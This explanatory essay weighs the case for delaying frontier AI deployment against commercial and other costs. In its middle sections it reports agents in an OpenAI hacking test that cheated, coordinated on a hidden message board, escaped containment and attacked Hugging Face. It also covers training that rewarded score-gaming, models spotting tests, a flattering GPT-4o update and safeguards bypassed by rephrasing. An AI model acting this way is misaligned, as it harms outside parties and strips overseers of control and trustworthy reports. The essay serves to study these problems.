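# Taking More Time Before Deploying Advanced AI: The Case for Delay and the Commercial Pressure Against It

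## What the argument for taking more time says

Many AI researchers think companies deploy advanced AI too quickly and should first fix more of the faults they already know about. Since September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies have argued much the same about their own industry. Commercial pressure discourages waiting, because a company that holds a model back gives up revenue and may lose customers and investors to a rival that doesn't.

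The dispute is about frontier models, the most capable AI models so far and those close to them. Developers are the companies and laboratories that train these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Deploying a model means releasing it to the public or using it inside the company that built it. Alignment means making a model reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Safety research covers alignment, testing, safeguards and the study of what happens inside models.

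### The premises and the people who reject them

Laid out step by step, the case for waiting rests on five claims:

1. Advanced AI has technical faults that its developers know about.
2. Some of these faults could do serious or irreversible harm.
3. Work before deployment can reduce them.
4. That work takes time.
5. The benefits of the model will still be there later.

Someone who accepts all five premises has a reason to wait but doesn't know how long, because the premises hold equally well whether a fault takes two weeks or twenty years to fix. The argument also assumes that somebody will do the repair work during the delay, and that a less careful rival won't release a similar model in the meantime.

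Researchers have documented the faults at length. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey that drew on more than 100 experts, cover most of these:

- Models make up information, write flawed code and give misleading advice.
- Training rewards a model for a high score, and some models learn to reach the score through a loophole without doing the task.
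- People can use models to help with fraud, cyberattacks or biological weapons, and can sometimes get past the safeguards by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps.
- Nobody understands well what happens inside a model between the question and the answer.
- Tests before release can miss dangerous behaviour, partly because models increasingly distinguish a test from real use.

Hardly anyone disputes that list of faults, but people disagree about how much harm they could do. When a widely publicised open letter called for a six-month pause in 2023, some critics thought it exaggerated what AI could do or would soon be able to do, according to The Conversation. China's foreign ministry has taken a similar line. White reported in September 2026 that its spokesman had accused US organisations of "fearmongering" (*AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*).

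Events have weakened this objection. Fist and Khan recount in *Should we pace AI self-improvement* that in July 2026 several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of the closed environment where the company was running them, took over one of its computing clusters, and attacked outside organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. It is good evidence that developers can temporarily lose control of a model, but much weaker evidence about how bad a later loss of control would be.

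People who favour early release tend to reject the claim about work before deployment, arguing that many faults appear only once millions of people use a model. Bengio and colleagues give this view some support when they describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world. But the gap also counts against early release, because it exposes the public to dangers that the tests missed, and some releases cannot be reversed, such as those of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download.

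In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He now thinks researchers can learn this from current models.

Others accept that safety research works but deny that it requires waiting. A developer can do it alongside capability work, or can add safeguards around a fault it has not fixed. When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added safeguards that pass questions on some risky topics to a less capable model. Anthropic explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it set these safeguards broadly, so that they catch some harmless requests too, in order to release the model "both safely and quickly". They trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. The model still has the dangerous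 ability, so safety depends on the safeguards holding. Whether waiting would have been better depends on how much a month of safety research lowers the risk from later models.

There are two objections to the claim that the benefits of advanced AI will still be available after a delay. First, a patient who dies this year gains nothing from a treatment that AI helps to find next year. Second, governments worry about their lead, the number of months by which a country or developer is ahead of its closest rival. If an authoritarian state overtakes a country that waited, that country may never get the benefits in the form it expected.

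Some critics accept all five claims and still doubt the conclusion. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* says the hard questions are practical ones about whether restraint is feasible and whether the forms of it that governments could actually achieve are desirable, especially between countries. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but argues that the companies in the race should not set its speed.

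### From training to release

Developing a frontier model begins with pretraining. The developer feeds an enormous quantity of text, images and other data through a network of simple connected units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the model makes a mistake. This takes a great deal of compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run AI models. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer then refines the model for particular tasks in post-training, which accounts for a growing share of recent progress.

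A developer can wait before any of this starts. In November 2026, Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*.

AI companies usually give a new model to their own staff first. Fist and Khan think that developers use their best models internally for weeks to months before the public sees them. One example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual skill at hacking. Its system card, the technical document that accompanies a launch, describes an alignment assessment that Anthropic ran before internal deployment. Staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026. A small set of outside organisations got access next, apparently well before the announcement on 7 April, according to *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*. Anthropic did not release the model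 to the general public.

A company can delay its own use of a new model in two ways. It can check the model for longer before letting staff use it, as Anthropic did briefly with Mythos Preview. Or it can impose a waiting period, a fixed time during which staff may use the model for ordinary work but not for research to build stronger models. Waiting periods are aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of stronger ones. Parekh reported that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

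Testing for release overlaps with internal use. What testers look for depends largely on the developer's safety policy, its published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs at each level of risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists tests of whether the model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, speed up AI research, act against its developers' intentions or carry out cyberattacks. METR, an independent evaluator, ran its own tests. The most familiar form of delay is lengthening the testing window, the time between testers' first access and the release. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 invites developers to submit frontier models for a voluntary 30-day review, as Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* explains.

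A developer can also release a model in stages, waiting between a limited release and a general one to fix the problems that the first users find. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, are the same model, but anyone can use the version with stricter safeguards, while only vetted people and organisations get the looser one. Delay does not have to be the only safeguard. Developers keep watching for misuse after release, and the Second Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends combining safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring.

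People who call for "slowing down" may mean any of four measures. Two of them are delaying release, which keeps a finished model from the public but lets its developer go on using it, and delaying internal use, which also keeps the model from the developer's own staff and systems. A longer wait before release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the OpenAI models that carried it out had not reached the public. Another danger, according to Fist and Khan, is that if a company holds back releases while continuing internal use, and progress speeds up, it could end up with far stronger AI than anyone else has, and the power that goes with it.

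Pacing slows the growth of AI capability without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as moderating when AIs above a specified level of capability appear within a given jurisdiction. In Fist and Khan's version, developers would also move people and compute from the riskiest research to safety work and wider use of existing AI.

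A pause is a complete stop to some stage of development or deployment for a stated time. It can begin on a fixed date or when a model fails a test. *Coordinated Pausing* describes four versions of the test-based pause. They range in strictness from developers pausing voluntarily under public pressure to a law that requires them to run the tests and stop if they find dangerous capabilities.

### How the argument spread

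The worry is much older than today's models. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) warned that human criticism of a machine "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". A machine only has to be faster than people for this to happen, not more intelligent. Wiener's example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Programs that learn made the problem worse. After 10 to 20 hours of play, a draughts program of the time could beat the person who wrote it. Wiener called for understanding to grow in step with performance, not for a moratorium, and rejected the assumption that using new powers faster is always better.

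*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, on 22 March 2023, brought the demand for a definite delay to a wide public. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, and outside auditors would check compliance.

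The six-month pause proposed in the open letter applied only to training, so companies could have kept selling the models they already had. In *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute suggested limiting the pause to training runs above some amount of computation. It also conceded that the new regulators, audits and liability rules in the letter would take longer than six months to set up. The pause was supposed to build the political will for them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who signed the letter, gave a more general reason in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*. He argued that societies already accept strict rules for chemicals, aircraft, drugs and cars, and that safety justifies some loss of speed.

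More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but the pause did not happen. Max Tegmark, who organised it, had not expected executives to stop. Six months later, he told The Guardian (2023) that they had kept going because they were locked in a "race to the bottom".

In 2026, people inside the AI companies revived the argument for taking more time. In July, more than a thousand employees of AI developers signed a letter asking the US government to help build tools for pacing AI development. White reported that in September, after Amodei's essay, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed a slowdown. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported independent evaluators but said companies also had to "accelerate and spread the benefits of AI".

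Four camps have formed. The first wants developers to release models early and fix the faults that use reveals. The second, the pacing camp, wants progress to continue at a speed that safety research can match, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". The third wants developers to stop all training of stronger models for a stated time, as the 2023 letter proposed. The fourth and strictest camp wants development to stop until someone has shown that stronger systems are safe. It most fears superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual tasks. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a complete shutdown in the same weeks as the 2023 letter. *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together*, by Marcus, quotes the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who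 said soon afterwards that developers should not scale AI up further until they understood whether they could control it.

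## How extra time makes an AI system safer

A delay makes a model safer only if people use the time to find a fault, work out its cause, fix it and check the fix. Sometimes the fault is outside the model. If a model is good at hacking, for instance, defenders can use the delay to fix the software it could attack.

### Finding, fixing and checking a fault

The work on a faulty model usually runs in this order:

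1. Testers find a failure. They need compute, and they often need a version of the model without its safeguards, which can hide what the model is able to do.
2. Researchers diagnose the failure. They need records of the model's training and behaviour, and help from the people who trained it.
3. The developer changes the model or its safeguards. Retraining takes a lot of compute, while a new monitor or a stricter network mostly takes engineers.
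4. Testers repeat the tests. They need some new ones as well, because a model can learn to pass a familiar test without losing the fault.
5. Outsiders check the result. They need access to the model and its records, and permission to publish what they find.

Extra months help most with inherently slow work, such as retraining a large model or reading long records of its behaviour. They help much less when something other than time is missing. Testers who cannot get access to a model will know little more about it after six months than after one. If nobody knows how to detect a certain kind of deception, researchers may or may not invent a method during a longer testing window. A company can also have enough time and fail to use it, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2026.

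### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. It used tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that work through a task on their own. They ran in a closed environment, without the safeguards that customers' models have. Each agent had to exploit a specific flaw in a piece of software, but many of the tasks were impossible. Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, discovered they could leave messages for one another, and got onto the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the automatic scoring worked.

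Two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 agents joined the attack, though their written reasoning shows they recognised it as unethical and outside their task. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use with safeguards.

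OpenAI staff saw signs of the fault well before the attack. According to the company's technical report, one team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission around 26 May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to find similar behaviour in a hacking test, but the on-call responders advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken control of an internal system. Staff rebuilt the system, closed the flaws they knew about and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day, and the intrusion into Hugging Face began on 11 July.

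That was more than six weeks after the first warning. The managers handling incidents had not understood what the message board meant, so an extra month before the July tests would probably have changed little.

OpenAI later searched the records of millions of training and test runs and found that training had rewarded the behaviour. In one training task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program found a way to copy it and received a high score. As training went on, agents more often cheated in this way, tried to probe the surrounding computer systems, and shared information they were not supposed to share. OpenAI believes the sharing grew out of legitimate training in which agents learned to work together through an approved tool.

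The hacking test then made the problem worse. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they worked. The test's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible, so OpenAI could have checked them before anything failed. The effects of training were harder to foresee and are harder to undo. OpenAI stopped training the research model on 25 July.

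OpenAI's repairs include monitors that now read agents' reasoning during training and testing and alert staff to suspicious behaviour. Staff are supposed to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI is also isolating its research systems more strictly and adding training against cheating and unauthorised access.

When OpenAI retested its current monitors, it found that they would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had already studied that attack, and catching a new one is harder. In preliminary experiments, a model's tendency to attack systems outside its task fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI ran it with the software and instructions that customers get. That drop came from the setup around the model, so the fault could return wherever a developer runs the same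 model without it. Researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

Developers can also retest for the same fault in later models. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was less likely to escape closed test environments (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). The result comes from the company's own controlled tests, and the model may have detected that it was being tested.

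The outside investigation shows what more time can add. OpenAI first invited the three investigators for two days, then asked them back twice, for six days in total. Wijk and colleagues say that both return visits substantially deepened their understanding and led them to revise their report. But the investigators also got better data. They began with about 285 records that OpenAI had selected for signs of the intrusion, and on the last visit received nearly 1,200 that a simple search had picked out. So it is hard to separate the effect of the extra time from that of the better data.

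Even then the check was incomplete. The investigators could not run the main model themselves, and their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards worked or whether the planned repairs would work. They could therefore confirm much of what the agents did, but not OpenAI's explanation of the cause or its claims about the repairs. More days at OpenAI's offices would not have let them check these without a wider agreement.

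Usage restrictions on commercial AI models kept Hugging Face from using them to investigate the attack, The Record reported, so it had to use an open-weight model on its own machines. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its models without the restrictive filters.

Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic has begun working with some. Its published reports already run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

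### Whether the work could have started in 2023

Amodei judges any proposed slowdown by asking "what would you do with the extra time?" He thinks nobody had a good answer in 2023, because that year's models could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks. He writes that studying their alignment risks felt like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes that if a slowdown gave developers an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and they spent it on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

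The Hugging Face incident is good evidence for this view. Researchers could hardly have studied how hundreds of agents organise an attack before models could work on a task long enough to take part in one. The damage was also small enough that people could learn from it. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more skilled group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. If he is right, developers have a fairly short period in which failures are realistic but still survivable.

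The opposing view is that safety work should start early, because developers build later systems on their first design choices, which then become hard to reverse. The incident supports this view too. OpenAI designed its test environment's controls for the threat as it understood it at the time, and is now replacing much of the security architecture of its research systems. It also trained agents to persist and collaborate because both make them useful, so it cannot simply remove those behaviors.

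Much of the repair work did not require a model from 2026. Engineers could have isolated agents from one another, built a quick way to shut down a test and decided who had the authority to use it. The 2023 open letter called for shared safety protocols and outside auditors, neither of which required a stronger model to study. Researchers could also observe cheating in much weaker systems, and OpenAI's report cites the company's own work on it from a decade ago. But that early work did not solve the problem, which supports Amodei's side of the argument.

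His comparison with bacteria therefore applies to only part of safety research. A pause in 2023 would have been a poor time to study collusion between agents, but developers could reasonably have used it to prepare for that research, though it is less clear whether they would have.

Waiting for more informative models could also put off a slowdown indefinitely, since researchers will probably learn more from next year's models than from this year's. The argument for slowing down now depends on current models being similar enough to dangerous ones that the lessons carry over. The incident makes that plausible for cheating and for escaping control. It is weaker evidence about a model that can hide its intentions from the people who read its reasoning, since these agents mostly discussed their cheating openly in their reasoning.

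Until recently, Amodei also opposed a slowdown for another reason. According to *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026), he still thought in January 2026 that slowing AI was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed down. Having a good use for the extra time does not answer that objection.

### What defenders repaired with Claude Mythos Preview

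In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and, through a programme called Project Glasswing, gave it to about 50 partners that build or maintain important software. The delay was meant to give them time to find and fix flaws in that software before models of similar strength became widely available.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000, of which 400 were serious. The update gives no total for the flaws the partners had fixed.

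Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and which often depend on volunteers. Here it published figures for each stage of the work:

| Stage, for serious flaws in open-source software | Number by 22 May 2026 |
|---|---:|
| Mythos Preview rated the flaw as serious | 6,202 |
| Reviewers had assessed it | 1,752 |
| Reviewers had confirmed it as real and serious | 1,094 |
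| Anthropic had reported it to the maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers had patched it | 75 |

Maintainers received some reports unreviewed because they had asked for them directly. If the unreviewed flaws prove real and serious at the same rate as the reviewed ones, there were nearly 3,900 serious flaws in all, and maintainers had patched about 2% of them.

Anthropic gave explanations for the low number. Some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, so the count was probably too low. The work had also barely started. By convention, people who find a flaw wait 90 days before making it public, so a maintainer who received a report on 22 May had until 20 August. Anthropic also acknowledged that it was adding to the workload of maintainers who were already overworked. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly.

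It is unclear exactly when this head start ended, but the public release of Claude Fable 5 in June, with its safeguards, suggests that it lasted about two months. The May figures are the closest available measure of what defenders achieved in that time. By May, Firefox's users had gained a good deal, while users of the open-source projects had gained much less.

More time did not clear the backlog. By October, participants in the programme had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The security company VulnCheck then examined Anthropic's public record of the open-source work and counted 37,966 reported findings, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings to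 the record but only 15 fixes.

KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), which compared this count with Anthropic's own figures, accepts only part of VulnCheck's criticism. The public record leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products, so the total number of fixes must be higher than 217. Still, if the record is roughly right about open-source software, another six months at the autumn's rate would add about 45 fixes.

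Too few people were available to make the repairs. Companies using Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model that was already public, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says they were faster largely because they were fixing their own code and did not have to go through volunteers. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* explains that the company has since decided to shift its support from finding flaws towards disclosing them, fixing them and getting the patches to users. Paying more maintainers during a short delay would probably have protected open-source users better than a longer delay with the same number of maintainers.

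### Whether AI can speed up the safety work

AI could do some of the safety research itself, so more would get done each month. But it also speeds up capability research. Amodei believes AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer of 2026, mainly because models now help build their successors.

If AI speeds up safety and capabilities research equally, developers reach a dangerous level of capability sooner, but they complete the same amount of safety work before then. However, some parts of safety work may not speed up, such as human judgement, outside review and repairs by other organisations.

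Suppose a dangerous level of capability is 24 months away, and AI then doubles the speed of capability research, leaving only 12 months. Suppose AI also doubles the speed of two-thirds of safety work, while the remaining third takes as long as before. A safety project that once took 12 months now takes eight, with four months for the slow part and four for the rest. Safety research is therefore 1.5 times as fast, so researchers can do 18 months' worth of work in the 12 months left. If AI had sped up neither capability nor safety research, they would have had time for 24 months' worth.

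These numbers are only an illustration. Capability research also has slow parts, including the supply of compute, and if these limit it more than the slow parts of safety research limit safety work, AI will speed up safety research more. But in this example, the slow third of safety research means that AI can make the whole at most three times faster, however fast AI becomes.

Project Glasswing shows such a limit in practice. Several partners told Anthropic that they were finding software flaws more than ten times as fast as before, but the people who had to check and patch the flaws could not keep up. This evidence comes from software security, so it is only indirect evidence about alignment research.

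The investigation of the Hugging Face incident is closer to alignment research. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the agents' messages and reasoning. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and they believe they could not have done the investigation in the time available without it. They did not measure how much faster it made them. They also found errors and poor judgements in the analysis that they had missed for some time, and they expect that others remain. They think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes.

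GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them about the other agents. When a model helps with safety research, people therefore have to check its work, which is slow. If they skip the checking, they may approve a repair that does not work.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up their work. He calls the companies' plans for this "nebulous". The disagreement is largely about whether models will soon be able to judge safety reliably or will mostly produce more material for people to check.

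A developer can improve the balance by using AI for safety research but not for capability research. In the example above, capability research would then stay at its old speed, leaving the full 24 months for safety research. With safety research at 1.5 times its old speed, 36 months' worth of safety work would get done in that time, twice as much as when AI accelerates both. A waiting period is meant to gain some of this advantage, but it is difficult to enforce because both kinds of research involve writing code, running experiments and finding errors.

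## What is lost by waiting

While researchers find and fix faults in a new model, the people who could have used it go without. Developers also miss what they would have learned from its use, and they may make a bigger jump in capability when the delay ends. A badly written rule requiring delay can also do harm.

### Benefits that arrive later

Amodei makes some of the largest claims for AI's benefits, though he wants to slow its development. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, every year of delay would mean a great many deaths that AI could have prevented, a loss that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has tried to calculate. But Amodei heads a company that sells AI, so he has a commercial interest in this forecast.

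The evidence for AI's current benefits is more modest. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, the investor Tewari (2026) cites field experiments that found productivity gains on some tasks and losses on others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed about 5,000 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant helped them resolve roughly 15% more problems an hour. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave GPT-4 to management consultants, who worked faster and better on most tasks. But on a task chosen to be too hard for the model, consultants using it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

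Both groups used models that are now several generations old, so delaying the next model would not affect these gains. Nor would it affect some of the security work, such as the patching companies did with Claude Opus 4.7. The open-weight model that Hugging Face used after the July attack was also already available. The agents had taken about 17,600 actions, too many to reconstruct by hand, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Other benefits need stronger models. Mozilla, for example, found many more Firefox flaws with Mythos Preview.

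Many firms have barely begun to use existing AI, and fast progress may be one reason. A firm that builds its work around today's model may get only part of the benefit of later ones unless it pays to rebuild. Suppose its system can capture 30% of future improvements, and there is an 80% chance that adopting AI later will pay off. In Tewari's model, if the firm learns nothing extra from installing AI now, faster progress makes waiting more attractive relative to adopting now, because 80% is more than 30%. Slower progress at the frontier could therefore encourage some firms to adopt current AI sooner. Nobody seems to have tested this theory on a real slowdown.

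How much customers lose also depends on how developers use their compute during a delay. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) models a developer that normally spends 50% of its compute on building stronger models, 5% on safety research and 45% on serving customers. If the developer used the model-building share to serve customers instead, Gan's formula implies that the value of its services would at first rise by about 45%. Customers would lose out later, when they would otherwise have had better models.

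If the developer gave all its compute to safety research for a time, customers would start losing value much sooner. In the version with the smallest loss, this lasts 7.5 months and customers lose 4.1% of the value they would have received over five years. In a more cautious version, they lose 13% over five years, including all the value from the first two. Gan based these figures on another group's judgements about AI progress, so they are more reliable for comparing plans than for estimating how large the loss would be.

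Drugs usually take 7 to 8 years to get through the American or European approval system, according to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. If a one-year delay means that AI finds a drug a year later, patients also get it a year later, though they would not feel that loss until the 2030s. Cutting two years from the approval process would more than make up for it. The delay would do less harm if AI produced more drugs than regulators could handle, as Amodei expects, because some of them would have spent the year in a queue anyway. It would do more harm if stronger AI could shorten the trials themselves, for example by predicting which drugs are toxic.

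A delay also leaves people exposed for longer to other dangers that a safe superintelligence might remove. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that each year of alignment research would lower the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI, such as human extinction, by about one percentage point. Nuclear war, climate change and natural disasters together add about 0.003 points of risk a year. Engineered pandemics and other new technologies add about 8% over the century, or 0.08 points a year if the risk is spread evenly. On these numbers waiting is clearly worth it, but the conclusion would reverse if a year of alignment research lowered the risk by less than about a twelfth of a point.

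### Faults that only wide use reveals

Suppose a model does something dangerous once in a million conversations. Testers who run 10,000 conversations have about a 1% chance of seeing it. If the public then has 100 million conversations with the model each day, the behavior will occur about 100 times daily. Other faults appear only in uses that no tester thought of.

OpenAI has long used this argument to defend what it calls iterative deployment. The company releases a series of models, each somewhat stronger than the last, instead of developing a very powerful system in private and releasing it all at once. It watches how people use and misuse each model and applies what it learns to the next. It also argues that governments and the public need experience with real systems to adapt to them.

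An update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, shows how release can reveal problems that tests miss. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025, and users soon noticed that ChatGPT had begun to flatter them, endorse their doubts and encourage anger and rash decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The update had done well in tests before release, and people in a small trial seemed to like it, but none of the tests measured flattery. OpenAI later blamed the fault partly on a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also admitted it had underestimated how many people went to ChatGPT for personal advice.

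The case supports early release less strongly than it seems to. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because the measurements were good. It might also have caught the fault by spending a few more weeks following up their complaint.

OpenAI could also undo the mistake quickly because it ran the model on its own computers. Developers of open-weight models can't withdraw a release this way. Even when a developer can withdraw a model, doing so does not help after someone has used it to make a biological weapon, or after it has escaped the developer's control. Releasing early to learn is therefore a good policy for faults that show up quickly and do limited damage, but a bad one for rare catastrophes.

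In *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's leaders still call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. But VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that these leaders want developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. The leaders warn that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

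A limited release can teach a developer some of the same lessons at lower risk. Tewari's model of firms adopting AI shows that a pilot is better than waiting whenever the expected value of what the firm learns exceeds the pilot's cost. A developer choosing between a limited release and none faces a similar calculation. Anthropic's partners learned a great deal about Mythos Preview's hacking skills without a public release, and Amodei treats Mythos Preview as proof that AI now matters for national security. However, 50 organisations looking for software flaws would probably not have discovered that a model flatters people who ask it for personal advice.

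### The jump when a pause ends

If developers stop training stronger models while chips and methods keep improving, the means to build a much stronger model pile up. Researchers call this a compute overhang. When the pause ends, a developer could skip several intermediate models and build one far beyond any that people have experience with. That would cancel part of the delay, and researchers would never get to study the skipped models.

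Compute and the efficiency of AI methods have both grown fast. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the compute used in leading training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

Suppose that each year compute grows fourfold and better methods make each unit of it three times as useful. Developers' effective compute then normally grows twelvefold a year. The table shows how much effective compute they could use at the end of a one-year pause.

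| What keeps improving during the pause | Growth in effective compute | Normal progress that could arrive at once |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chips and methods | 12-fold | 12 months |
| Chips only | 4-fold | about 7 months |
| Methods only | 3-fold | about 5 months |
| Neither | none | none |

The last column assumes that capability follows effective compute and that developers use all their resources in the first training run. If the pause covers only large training runs, researchers may keep improving methods with small ones, and nearly a year's progress could come at once. If good methods depend on large experiments, the jump will be smaller.

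*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) explores what follows if methods do depend on compute. In its model, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. A slowdown in chips would then slow progress in methods too, so no overhang would build up. In the paper's illustrative forecast, AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029 if compute growth slows. The model leaves out the possibility that AI will rapidly improve its own methods without more chips, which many people now fear.

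Even when compute accumulates during a pause, research may not speed up in proportion. In Gan's model, research speed grows with the square root of compute, so four times the compute only doubles the speed. If a developer pauses for a year before starting work that would have taken 18 months, Gan's equations imply that the work then takes about 11 months, so the developer finishes about 5 months late instead of 12.

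The developer could also return to its original pace after the pause. It would then need only an eighth of its compute for training, instead of half, and could give the rest to safety research or customers. This would preserve the full 12-month delay. But a developer in a race would be tempted to use the spare compute to train faster, so any rule that imposes a pause should also limit how fast training may grow afterwards. Pacing reduces this problem because developers keep training new models in smaller steps.

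Cheap hardware also brings in more developers. McAleese worries that a hardware overhang would let small teams build very dangerous systems, and that these teams might have no money for safety staff. He suggests slowing hardware progress as well, though he admits chipmakers have strong reasons to resist.

A pause also becomes easier to break over time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, imagines two countries that pause together, with one six months ahead of the other. At the start, the trailing country would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly resumed work. After two years of growth in compute, it would need less than six months. These figures depend on assumed inputs, but the longer a pause lasts, the less time the parties have to detect cheating.

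### Rules that delay the wrong developers

A rule that makes one developer safer can still increase the total risk. Gan tested several rules in a simulation where they applied only to the leader, while the developer behind it continued without them. One was a ceiling on the leader's monthly risk of catastrophe. Another allowed the leader to use only older models for research, much as Amodei's waiting period would, though for longer. Both lowered the leader's own risk but raised the total, because they slowed the leader most in the final stretch, when models were very capable and the less careful developer could catch up. Requiring minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research spread the delay more evenly.

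Critics of the 2026 proposals are more worried about regulatory capture, where companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Karpf points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan obvious "regulatory capture". He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of audits and evaluators, while companies with many small custom models cannot. For example, compliance costs of $10 million a year would take 0.1% of a company's revenue if it earns $10 billion, but all of it if it earns $10 million.

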